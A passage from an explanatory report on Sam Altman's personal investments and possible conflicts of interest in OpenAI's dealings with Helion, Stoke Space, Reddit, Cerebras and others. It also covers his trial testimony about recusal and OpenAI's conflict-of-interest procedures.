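OpenAI's other reply is to point to who its accusers are. After the $97 billion takeover offer of February 2025, Altman suggested that Musk was simply trying to slow down a competitor, according to Bloomberg. After Molo's cross-examination, Altman's lawyers complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported. The jury then found for OpenAI in less than two hours, but on the ground that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman is honest.

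Musk's motives are a good reason to distrust how he describes Altman, and the same caution applies to Amodei, Sutskever and Murati. But their motives don't justify ignoring documents, or testimony that other witnesses confirm. Toner and McCauley made some of the most serious complaints, and neither was running a competitor when she voted to remove Altman.

The argument that Altman's critics are political opponents is weaker. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into his finances, according to Yellow's *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial*. Some of them may have partisan motives, but those motives don't affect whether the claims they took from the Journal are true.

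The doubts that started the dispute came from OpenAI's own shareholders, who would lose money if they damaged the company without good cause, so neither rivalry nor politics explains those doubts.

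## Helion, the deal at the centre of the dispute

The shareholders' worry about Altman's investments is easiest to test on Helion, because he has dealt with the company for years and many of those dealings have a known price. Helion is also the largest of the nine holdings in the trial exhibit. OpenAI rejected Altman's proposal that it invest in Helion but signed agreements for electricity that Helion cannot yet produce.

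### What Helion is building

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, wants to make electricity from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* explains the method. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma (an extremely hot, electrically charged gas) at each end of a long machine and fire the rings at each other. The rings merge, and magnets squeeze them until atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. Most other designs would use the heat to boil water and turn a turbine. Helion claims that its method can recover electricity with more than 95% efficiency, so fusion would have to make up only the small loss.

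Helion has repeatedly missed its own deadlines. David Kirtley, its chief executive, said in 2014 that it could have a reactor running in three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. Helion later said that Polaris, its seventh prototype, could demonstrate "net electricity" (more than the machine consumes) as soon as 2024. No published results show that it has done so. In 2026 Helion changed its stated goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", according to Neuhauser's *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). A machine could meet that goal while using far more electricity than it made.

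### Altman's stake and the first power agreement

Jin and Clark say Altman first acquired Helion shares in 2014, but he testified that he first invested in 2015, the year he became Helion's chairman. Most of the money he is known to have invested came later. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that he personally put $375 million into Helion's $500 million round in 2021. He had been running OpenAI for two years by then, so the defence that he invested early doesn't apply to that investment.

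The 2021 round included a further $1.7 billion that depended on Helion reaching performance milestones, according to *Helion Energy Raises $2.2 Billion With Series E Round* (2021), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised Helion. Investors appear to have paid little or none of it, since the main sums from the 2021, 2025 and 2026 rounds account for $1.39 billion of the $1.5 billion Helion had raised in total by June 2026.

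Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He was chairman of Helion, the potential seller, and chief executive of OpenAI, the potential buyer.

Zilis told the jury that she found the proposed power deal "super out of left field" because it was unlike the other deals the board had considered and was a "major bet on a speculative technology", Wang recorded. Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion energy at scale. But Zilis left the board in 2023, and the companies signed their first agreement in 2024, after Taylor's board had taken over. It is unclear how closely the signed terms matched the proposal she saw. Her testimony is good evidence of how the idea looked to a director at the start, but not of whether the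 final agreement was bad.

Altman said he did not sign the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He had raised the idea with the directors and vouched for it, which that definition leaves out. He also said that securing energy and computing took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, including while he chaired Helion's board. He therefore had a large part in deciding how much power OpenAI needed when Helion hoped to supply some of it.

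Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. He described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity to do so later.

### The approach to SoftBank

In January 2025 Helion announced that it had raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Altman invested in that round. *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reports, citing one unnamed person, that he also asked SoftBank to take part while SoftBank was negotiating its $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI finalised the $40 billion round about two months after Helion's announcement (Ghaffary, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, 2025).

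SoftBank invested in Helion, and other outlets list it among the backers, so only the account of Altman's request depends on the single source. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff, Business Today reported, citing the Journal article.

If Altman did ask, SoftBank would have had a reason to do him the favour, because it was bargaining with him over the price and terms of OpenAI's shares. He would then have had a reason to offer SoftBank better terms at OpenAI's expense. Even if SoftBank had supplied all $425 million of Helion's round, that would have been about 1% of $40 billion. A discount of roughly 1% on the OpenAI shares would have repaid it in full, and outsiders would have had almost no chance of spotting it.

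Nobody has produced evidence of such a discount. SoftBank invested in Helion again in 2026, as it would if it liked the company on its merits. But it was still a major investor in OpenAI then, so it had some reason to keep Altman happy.

Recusal would not have helped here. OpenAI was not a party to Helion's fundraising, so its directors had no vote for Altman to sit out. They would have learned of the request only if someone had told them.

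### The $500 million proposal

Helion was behind on its promises and running short of cash, and it hoped to raise $1 billion. Altman next asked OpenAI itself to lead the round and supply about half the money, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. That was more than six times what investors had valued Helion at in January 2025.

The trial exhibit valued Altman's stake in Helion at $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, when the company's latest valuation was still $5.4 billion. He therefore owned about 31.5% of it, which fits his testimony that he held roughly a third. The table applies that percentage to the other valuations to estimate what his stake would have been worth.

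| Valuation of Helion | Where the figure comes from | Altman's 31.5% | Share of Helion that $500 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.4 billion | January 2025 round | $1.7 billion | 9.3% |
| $15 billion | Smaller round planned without OpenAI | $4.7 billion | 3.3% |
| $35 billion | Altman's proposal | $11.0 billion | 1.4% |

These figures ignore dilution, the fall in each existing owner's percentage when a company issues new shares, but it makes little difference to Altman's total. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would be worth $34 billion and his stake $10.7 billion.

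OpenAI would have paid $500 million for 1.4% of Helion. The deal would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake by about $9 billion, or nearly $19 for every dollar OpenAI invested. Forbes estimated his entire fortune at about $4 billion in May 2026, Reuters reported. The $500 million was about 0.4% of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round. OpenAI might review an investment of that size fairly lightly if its chief executive had no financial interest in the deal.

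But the $9 billion gain would have been only on paper. Investors would have paid $1 billion for about 3% of Helion's shares. The $35 billion comes from applying their price to the other 97%, which nobody was offering to buy. To collect his $11 billion, Altman would have needed buyers for almost a third of a company that has no revenue and has raised only about $1.5 billion in total since it began in 2013. Investors in late rounds also often get special rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold, so the price of their shares can overstate what older shares are worth.

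A high paper value is still useful to the person who holds it. Altman already borrows against startup shares, and a bank will usually lend more against shares with a higher price. It is not publicly known whether he has pledged his Helion shares. A high valuation also lets a company raise money by selling a smaller stake. To raise $1 billion, Helion would have had to sell about 16% of itself at its old valuation, but only about 3% at $35 billion. Altman would then have kept more of the company if the machine eventually worked.

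### The staff's doubts and OpenAI's refusal

OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some stayed out of an internal Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

An employee could have thought the deal proper and still preferred not to write about it, because Musk was already suing OpenAI and accusing its leaders of enriching themselves. The detail about the channel is therefore less damning than it sounds. Still, keeping objections out of writing would have made them harder for directors to find.

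The doubts about the technology are easier to assess, because several physicists have raised similar ones. Helion's co-founder John Slough, who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that firing the plasma rings together so fast makes them dangerously unstable before fusion can take place. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas wrote that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he said he was on the pessimistic side about every fusion company.

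Kirtley answers that Slough relies on dated models and that Helion's pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Helion gives Lackner a similar reply, that the nuclei need to stay hotter than the electrons only for the length of a pulse. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on how its plasma performs. A company considering a $500 million investment would normally ask to see unpublished results, so OpenAI's staff may have known more than the outside critics.

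OpenAI declined to invest. That looks like a good decision on price alone, since the investors who funded Helion in 2026 paid less than half as much per share as OpenAI would have. At their price, a $500 million stake bought at a $35 billion valuation would have been worth about $220 million. This comparison is slightly unfair to Altman's proposal, because OpenAI's backing might have persuaded other investors to pay more.

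### The right to buy 50 gigawatts

OpenAI made a separate agreement with Helion, giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. Business Today compared that with the output of about 25 Hoover Dams. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the talks on 23 March. OpenAI would initially be guaranteed 12.5% of Helion's production, and the companies were discussing 5 gigawatts by 2030 as a step towards 50. Many conditions were still open, including where Helion would generate the power. Altman testified in May that he knew of a March 2026 agreement but was not familiar with its details.

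The quantities are far larger than anything Helion has planned in detail. Orion, its first commercial plant, is supposed to produce 50 megawatts, so OpenAI's 50 gigawatts would take a thousand plants of that size. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's output in 2030, Helion would need the equivalent of 800 Orions by then. An executive has acknowledged that Orion won't reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

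The agreement is therefore not believable as a forecast. It could still be a sensible purchase for OpenAI, which has the right to buy the power but no duty to, and may lose very little if Helion never builds the plants. Other technology companies have made similar deals with fusion startups. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy 50 megawatts from Helion, with financial penalties if the power doesn't arrive, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Helion's rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems. OpenAI's agreement is for 250 times as much power as Google's. The terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI gave in return or whether it has protection against delays like Microsoft's.

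On the day Axios reported the talks, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board, as Lamba reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He said he would keep a financial interest and stay out of negotiations. "From a governance perspective, this will make things easier for both companies," he wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman quit Helion's board amid partnership plans* (2026).

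He was right about that, because a director owes loyalty to the company on whose board he sits, and nobody can be fully loyal to both the buyer and the seller of the same electricity. But he had been chairman for about a decade, including when the companies signed the 2024 agreement, and leaving did not reduce his stake. The companies also presented the partnership as something they were starting to explore "at significant scale". Helion's spokesperson mentioned only the previously announced deals with Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor, although OpenAI had held an agreement with Helion for more than a year.

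### The smaller round and where Helion stands now

Without OpenAI, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, according to the Journal's April account. On 4 June it announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money, Mathur (2026) reported in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*. Another $35 million in September brought the round to $500 million, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. That was half the amount Helion had first sought, at less than half the valuation.

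At the June valuation, Altman's stake is worth about $4.7 billion if only the new shares in that round reduced his percentage. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article that draws on a Journal analysis, gives at least $4.1 billion. The lower figure may reflect other share issues that reduced his percentage, or it may be a cautious minimum. By either figure, he had gained more than $2 billion on paper since the end of 2025.

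Thrive Capital, which led the round, is a major backer of OpenAI and worked to reinstate Altman in 2023. The Journal described it as closely associated with him. Its willingness to pay $15.5 billion is therefore weaker evidence of Helion's value than the same offer from an investor without those ties. Other investors, including Lux Capital, Peak XV Partners and Bill Ford, the executive chair of Ford Motor, paid the same price. They may have judged Helion's value for themselves, but investors who join a round often accept the price the lead investor negotiated.

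Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, both firsts for a privately developed machine. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reported that Washington state's health department gave Helion two licences for Orion in June, covering radioactive materials and emissions to the air. In October, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the US Commerce Department plans to invest $175 million in the company.

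But its timetable has slipped again. In 2026 Helion removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. Neuhauser reported that Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference: "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028." Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether beginning operations includes supplying any electricity.

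### Did the safeguards work?

Altman's defenders can point to OpenAI's refusal of the deal. The chief executive asked for a deal that would have added about $9 billion to his stake on paper, but he took no part in the formal decision, and the company turned him down. This is good evidence that he could not simply direct OpenAI's money into his own startup, since a board he controlled would probably have said yes.

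The refusal is weaker evidence that the conflict-of-interest rules caused it. The public accounts don't explain who made the decision or why. The staff doubted the technology, which would have been reason enough to refuse even at a company with no conflict rules. A harder test would be a startup whose product clearly worked but whose shares were overpriced, because the staff would have less reason to object and the directors would have to notice the problem themselves.

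The doubters can answer that Altman's stake could gain without any investment from OpenAI. Helion cited the power agreement to prospective investors while raising money, so its managers evidently expected the contract to help. Investors then valued the company at nearly three times its 2025 price. Some of that rise must have had other causes, since Polaris had reached its new milestones in February and the growth of data centres was making investors keen on any new source of power. No funding round took place between those test results and the March agreement, so there is no price from those weeks to help separate their effects.

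Helion's existing shares rose in value by about $9.6 billion between the two rounds. If the OpenAI agreement accounted for even a tenth of that, it added roughly $300 million to Altman's stake. But OpenAI may have lost nothing by it. To show that the company was harmed, the doubters would need evidence from the agreement's terms, such as an upfront payment or a promise not to buy from Helion's competitors.

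Both arguments can be right, because a refusal to invest and a contract to buy power affect Altman's wealth differently. OpenAI kept its $500 million, but Helion could still use OpenAI's name to attract other investors. Stricter recusal would not change that, since prospective investors care that OpenAI signed, not who took part in the negotiations. As long as Altman owns a large part of Helion, he stands to gain from any agreement that makes Helion look more valuable, however carefully his colleagues negotiate.

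## Altman's other holdings and their dealings with OpenAI

Altman owned almost a third of Helion and chaired it for about a decade, which was unusual for him. He has a much smaller share in most of his other startups. But if he steers OpenAI's business towards companies he has a stake in, Helion is unlikely to be the only one to benefit, so his other holdings are a useful check on the doubters' argument.

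### How the portfolio grew

Gulf News reported that Altman was an investor at Y Combinator from 2011 to 2019, which gave him a steady supply of young companies to back. In April 2012 he and his brother Jack founded Hydrazine with $21 million. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sam Altman*, most of that money came from the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman put 75% of the fund into Y Combinator companies. The Information reported that he also launched a fund called Apollo Projects with Jack and their brother Max.

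Counts of his investments vary widely. By December 2023, the research firm PitchBook had found 125 that he made personally and about two dozen more through linked funds. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), the Journal's first long investigation of his wealth, reported his own estimate of more than 400 companies. It valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more in early 2024. PitchBook specializes in tracking startup deals and had apparently found well under half of his, which suggests that an ordinary OpenAI shareholder could see very little.

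Altman has kept adding to his portfolio since his Y Combinator years. PitchBook counted more than 20 new investments in 2023, when he was already running OpenAI. Some of his newer investments depend directly on the AI boom. Jin and colleagues named Apex Security, which aims to sell security software to companies that use AI, and Exowatt, which works on energy for large data centres.

Hydrazine has also managed other people's money. Fortune (2023) reported that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested with it twice and was the only outside investor in its fourth fund. A fund manager is supposed to seek good returns for his investors, so Altman had a duty to someone else as well as a personal financial interest, and promising to ignore his own gains would not have removed that duty.

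### Why the credit line matters

Altman has borrowed from JPMorgan, his longtime bank, to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in private companies. Jin and colleagues called this rare among venture capitalists and risky, since a large share of startups fail.

Suppose Ana, the bakery executive, owns $10 million of shares in a flour mill, and her bank will lend her up to 40% of their value. She borrows $4 million and buys part of an oven maker. If the mill's value halves, the bank's limit falls to $2 million, and she must quickly repay $2 million or pledge other assets. Without the loan, she could have waited for the mill to recover. If the mill's value doubles instead, she can borrow another $4 million without selling any shares. A contract between her bakeries and the mill now affects how much cash she can raise this year, as well as how rich she may be when she sells.

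Startup shares make this effect less predictable. They do not trade daily, so their price usually comes from the latest funding round, and rounds may be a year or more apart. A contract with OpenAI signed shortly before a round could raise the value of the collateral until the next one. JPMorgan may well apply its own, more cautious valuations, and the terms of Altman's loan are not public.

### The nine companies in the trial exhibit

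On 12 May 2026, Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held or had held shares. The table shows the values Reuters gave for four of the stakes and what is known of each company's dealings with OpenAI.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake, 31 December 2025 | Dealing with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity |
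| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth at least $10 billion |
| Reddit | Online discussion | Sold | $200 million data deal |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported | Planned to run devices on OpenAI software |
| Degree (Lattice) | Staff management software | Not reported | Not described |
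| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported | Not described |
| Trialspark (Formation Bio) | AI-based drug development | Not reported | Not described |

The four reported values total about $2.6 billion, roughly two-thirds of Altman's fortune, which Forbes put at $4 billion. The comparison is loose because Forbes may have used different share prices and would normally subtract his debts. Still, the nine companies are a tiny part of his portfolio of 400 by number but a large part by value. Helion accounts for most of the difference. Leaving it out of both totals lowers the share of his fortune to about 39%.

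Reuters's list of nine companies may be incomplete. Musk's complaint, as quoted in Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, alleges that in 2019 Altman caused OpenAI to sign a $51 million deal with Rain AI for AI chips while he held a significant interest in the company. Rain is not on the list, perhaps because the deal never led to any purchases. The complaint also alleges that Altman's holding companies owned 15% of Humane, more than either of its founders. Both claims come from Musk, who as Altman's opponent in the lawsuit has a strong incentive to present them unfavorably.

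### Stoke Space

Stoke Space, a company near Seattle, is developing a reusable rocket. Altman approached it in the summer of 2025 because he was interested in putting data centres in orbit, where they might eventually cost less to run than on the ground, according to BGR's *Sam Altman Wants OpenAI To Go To Space*. He proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or gradually take control of it. Under one version of the proposal, OpenAI would have made a series of investments worth billions of dollars, according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk*.

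OpenAI would therefore have supplied the money, and Altman's family already owned shares. Business Today reported that his husband had made the investment through Hydrazine, which by then was the couple's family office. This barely reduces the conflict of interest, because Altman's household would still benefit from any gain.

If OpenAI had bought new shares from Stoke, Stoke would have received the cash and Hydrazine's stake would have gained only on paper, as Altman's Helion stake would have under the $500 million proposal. If OpenAI had bought Stoke outright, it would have had to pay the existing shareholders, including Hydrazine. No press account gives the size of Hydrazine's stake, so that payment could have been trivial or very large.

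GeekWire reported that the talks picked up in the autumn and then stopped, while TRT World's *Sam Altman eyes space deal that could spark his sharpest clash yet* described them as off and on. The accounts do not explain why they ended. OpenAI had just declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which was losing ground to Google's Gemini, and was pausing other launches, so a deal with a rocket company would have been hard to justify. According to Business Today, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active after someone had enquired about them, so it is possible that attention from reporters helped to end them. There is no sign that a director stopped the deal because of Hydrazine's shares.

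In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that data centres in space were "ridiculous", which surprised some people involved in the negotiations. Someone trying mainly to raise the value of Stoke's shares would have been foolish to disparage a possible market for its rockets. The remark fits better with an executive who had been enthusiastic about an idea and then dropped it.

Whether Altman told OpenAI enough is a separate question from what his motives were. When the press first covered the talks in late 2025, reporters treated them mostly as a new part of his rivalry with Musk. The public learned of Hydrazine's stake only from the Journal report in April. It is unclear whether OpenAI's directors knew of it sooner.

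### Reddit

Altman's ties to Reddit go back to Y Combinator, and he was briefly Reddit's chief executive in 2014. Fortune (2024) reported that shortly before Reddit listed in 2024, entities connected with him owned 8.7% of the company, more than twice the share of its co-founder Steve Huffman. Some of those entities were venture funds, so part of any gain belonged to other investors.

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay to use Reddit's content in ChatGPT and other products. Reddit's shares rose 10% after the announcement, and the stake held by Altman and his entities, by then 7.6%, gained $69 million to reach $754 million. Those figures imply that Reddit's market value rose by about $900 million, on a deal that Molo later valued at $200 million. Investors evidently thought the deal was worth more to Reddit than the payments, perhaps because it suggested that other AI companies would have to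 pay too.

A contract can thus enrich a shareholder by far more than his share of the price. Altman's side owned 7.6% of Reddit, and 7.6% of the $200 million price is only about $15 million. A director who checked only whether OpenAI was paying a fair price for the data would have missed most of Altman's gain.

OpenAI said at the time that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it, according to Business Insider. At the Musk trial, Molo accused Altman of having an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman testified that the two companies worked out the deal through mediation after Reddit threatened to sue, and that OpenAI's directors wanted him involved because he was the person most familiar with the matter. He said the board kept final approval of the terms. "I had other people in the room with me," he said, calling this "a well-discussed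 standard corporate recusal".

Calling Altman "recused" stretches the word, because a recused executive normally leaves the room and he stayed. OpenAI's 2024 statement may still be accurate, since one executive can lead talks that another attends, but few readers would have guessed from it that Altman was negotiating. In his favour, the directors knew about his shares and had invited him anyway. They may have decided that his knowledge of Reddit was worth the risk, and a company facing a lawsuit had its own reasons to settle. Comparing the price OpenAI paid with what Reddit charged other AI companies for similar data would be a good test of whether OpenAI overpaid.

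Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025. The sale ended this conflict and gave him cash, which a rise in Helion's valuation would not.

### Cerebras

Press reports have valued Altman's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras at between $3.2 million and about $30 million. Nearly all of these figures refer to the same shares at different dates. Altman held 89,373 shares, according to court documents reported by Fahrutdinov in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* gives the earlier share prices, and the newsletter Newcomer gives the stake's value at the close of the first day's trading.

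| Point in time | Price per share | Value of 89,373 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial exhibit, end of 2025 | About $36 | $3.2 million |
| Funding round led by Tiger Global | $89 | $8.0 million |
| Listing price, May 2026 | $185 | $16.5 million |
| First trade, 14 May 2026 | $350 | $31.3 million |
| First day's close | About $309 | $27.6 million |

The figure in the exhibit matches the price of Cerebras's 2025 funding round, which took place before Cerebras and OpenAI announced their contract in January 2026. Molo questioned Altman two days before Cerebras shares began trading, so the figure the jury saw soon looked very low.

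OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras over three years for more than $10 billion, The American Bazaar reported. By April the contract was worth $20 billion, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). Cerebras had sold only about $510 million of products and services the previous year, so OpenAI's order must have greatly improved its prospects as a listed company.

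But OpenAI shared in the gain. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for about a tenth of the company. The warrants become usable in stages, with about a sixth tied to the loan and roughly another 17% to Cerebras keeping an average valuation of $40 billion for a month.

At the listing price, Cerebras was worth about $35 billion. OpenAI's potential stake of a tenth was therefore worth about $3.5 billion, before subtracting the price of exercising its warrants. Altman owned about 0.05% of the company, so OpenAI's potential stake was about 200 times as large as his. A chief executive trying to enrich himself at OpenAI's expense would be unlikely to secure so much of the benefit for OpenAI.

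Weinberg reports in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that Altman also appeared in a video promoting Cerebras's listing and praised its chips. This looks awkward because he owned shares, but a successful listing was in OpenAI's interest too. He first bought shares in 2017, long before the OpenAI contract. By the end of the first day of trading, he had gained about $24 million, less than 1% of his estimated fortune. His Cerebras stake is a conflict of interest that a listed company would have to examine, but it is weak evidence that his investments distorted OpenAI's decisions.

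### Retro Biosciences and Merge Labs

At the end of 2025, Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences was worth $258 million, about 80 times as much as his Cerebras stake, though it has attracted much less attention. Retro aims to add ten years to the average human lifespan. Altman invested $180 million in the company, so his stake had gained 43% if he had added nothing since. In 2023, he told MIT Technology Review that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Retro and Helion.

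A contract's size is therefore a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. OpenAI might give a small drug company technical help that costs OpenAI little and barely appears in its accounts. That help could persuade investors that the drug company was ahead of its competitors, and Altman, as a shareholder, would gain from their optimism. For Retro, directors would need to ask whether OpenAI offered comparable help to drug companies in which he had no shares.

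At Merge Labs, by contrast, Altman has a role but reportedly no financial stake. He helped found the company as a rival to Musk's Neuralink and sits on its board. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge and would collaborate with it on AI. Business Today gave no figure for OpenAI's investment.

If Altman owns nothing in Merge, he does not profit when its value rises, but he still has divided duties, as he did when he chaired Helion. He might also care about the success of a company he helped start, particularly one competing with Musk. His spokesman's statement that he owns no shares would be more reassuring if it also covered Hydrazine and his husband, given how the family came to own part of Stoke.

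### Brockman's linked holdings

When Altman recuses himself from a decision, another executive has to make it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would often be an obvious choice, but he has invested in some of the same companies.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that he held shares in Cerebras and Helion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). He had owned the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. Newcomer put his Cerebras holding at about 78,000 shares, worth $24 million after the first day of trading. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman confirms IPO exploration and $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that he also had $471 million in Stripe, where he once worked, and a stake in the cloud provider CoreWeave.

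Brockman's tie to Altman's fund is more troubling. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his family office, then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, heard about it from Altman and warned Musk by email that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". When asked in court if he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

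Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, about 3,000 times the original value of that gift. Today he would lose far more from a bad deal for OpenAI than he could gain from a good one for Altman's fund. His incentives were different in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and the $10 million was presumably a large part of his wealth. The gift still means that OpenAI cannot treat him as a neutral substitute for Altman without first checking what both men own. If Brockman's share of the family office includes its holding in Stoke, he had an interest in that proposal as well.

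### Telling favour from coincidence

In June 2026 the Journal counted more than 80 investments by Altman and found that at least ten of the companies, about one in eight, had discussed business with OpenAI. Altman's own estimate is 400 or more companies. Ten would be only one in 40 of those, but the true share could be higher because the Journal could not have checked companies it did not know about.

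Neither proportion proves favouritism. OpenAI buys electricity, chips, data and office software, and it can sell its models to almost any business, so an investor in hundreds of technology startups would own stakes in some of its suppliers and customers by chance. Stripe is the obvious example, because it handles payments for much of the industry and OpenAI has to collect payments from its subscribers. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe is large, but OpenAI would have had good reason to use the company even if he had owned none of it.

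The overlap between Altman's investments and OpenAI's suppliers could be greater than chance would produce and still be innocent. Altman invests in energy and computing because he expects the world to need much more of both, and he runs OpenAI on the same expectation. Founders he has funded can also reach him more easily than strangers can. This gives them an advantage over other suppliers, but it does OpenAI little harm if its staff judge their offers by the usual standards.

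A fair test would compare Altman's startups with similar ones in which he has no shares, such as other Y Combinator companies of the same age and industry. The Journal's count would be unremarkable if one in eight of those had also discussed business with OpenAI, but it would need explaining if only one in 50 had. The next step would then be to examine the terms. Signs of favouritism would include OpenAI paying Altman's companies more than rival suppliers asked, giving them earlier access to its models, or signing with them over the objections of its own specialists. A run of contracts signed just before his companies raised money would also be suspicious.

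By those standards, the completed deals with known terms look fairly ordinary. Cerebras gave OpenAI a large potential stake in the chipmaker, and Reddit was threatening legal action. The rejected Helion investment and the abandoned Stoke deal look worse, because Altman was urging OpenAI to buy into companies in which he or his family already owned shares. But two proposals are too few to show a pattern, and he may also have recommended companies in which he had no stake. OpenAI's directors could check by listing every investment he has urged the company to make, including those it rejected, and marking the ones in which he, his husband or his funds held shares.

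## How OpenAI handles conflicts, and what a listing would add

OpenAI's directors already have a procedure for deals in which an executive has a personal stake. The company has not published it, but testimony, tax returns and press reports give a rough idea of how it works.

Suppose Altman owns 20% of a battery maker that wants to sell to OpenAI. He should already have listed the stake in a yearly disclosure. When the deal comes up, he tells the board about his stake and takes no part in the decision. OpenAI's energy and finance staff compare the offer with other suppliers' offers. Directors with no stake in the battery maker, probably sitting as the audit committee, then read the staff's assessment and approve the contract, refuse it or ask for better terms.

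### What OpenAI has made public

The most detailed official evidence is the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The nonprofit stated that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required directors, officers and key employees to disclose possible conflicts every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. It counted eight of its nine directors as independent. It also reported no "excess benefit transaction", the tax term for a deal in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets in return.

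Altman signed the return in November 2025 under penalty of perjury, which gives these answers some credibility. But OpenAI could answer "yes" to the enforcement question while doing very little to enforce the policy. In its return on the 2021 form, OpenAI explained that the nonprofit's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. It didn't mention anyone checking executives' disclosures against what they owned.

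The board strengthened the policy in March 2024, when it made Altman a director again. The same day, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, but it named only one committee, on mission and strategy. Tong and Tiwary (2024) noted that the board gave few details of the changes.

Most of what outsiders know about the audit committee comes from the Journal report. The new board created the audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, according to the passage the House Oversight Committee quoted when it asked OpenAI for the policy. OpenAI has not said how large a deal must be before the audit committee sees it, whether a spouse's investments count, or how often the committee has rejected a deal. The question about spouses matters because Altman's husband made the family's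 investment in Stoke Space.

The tax return doesn't provide this missing information, because it covers the nonprofit's own dealings and not those of the business it controls. The nonprofit answered "no" when asked whether it had done business with its officers or with companies in which insiders held a controlling share, which the form sets at 35%. Altman's stake in Helion, about 31.5%, is just under that threshold on its own, and OpenAI's business, not the nonprofit, would normally buy the electricity. The answer could therefore be accurate even though OpenAI had dealings with all nine companies in the trial exhibit.

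### Altman's descriptions of recusal

Altman described his recusals in several ways at the Musk trial. The Mendocino Voice reported that he said his conflicts were fully disclosed and he recused himself from transactions as appropriate. According to Outlook Business, he said he had stayed out of discussions where a conflict could arise, and called this routine. GeekWire reported a much narrower answer about Helion, covering only the final decision and terms. In the Reddit case, he spoke of recusal even though he had taken part in the negotiations.

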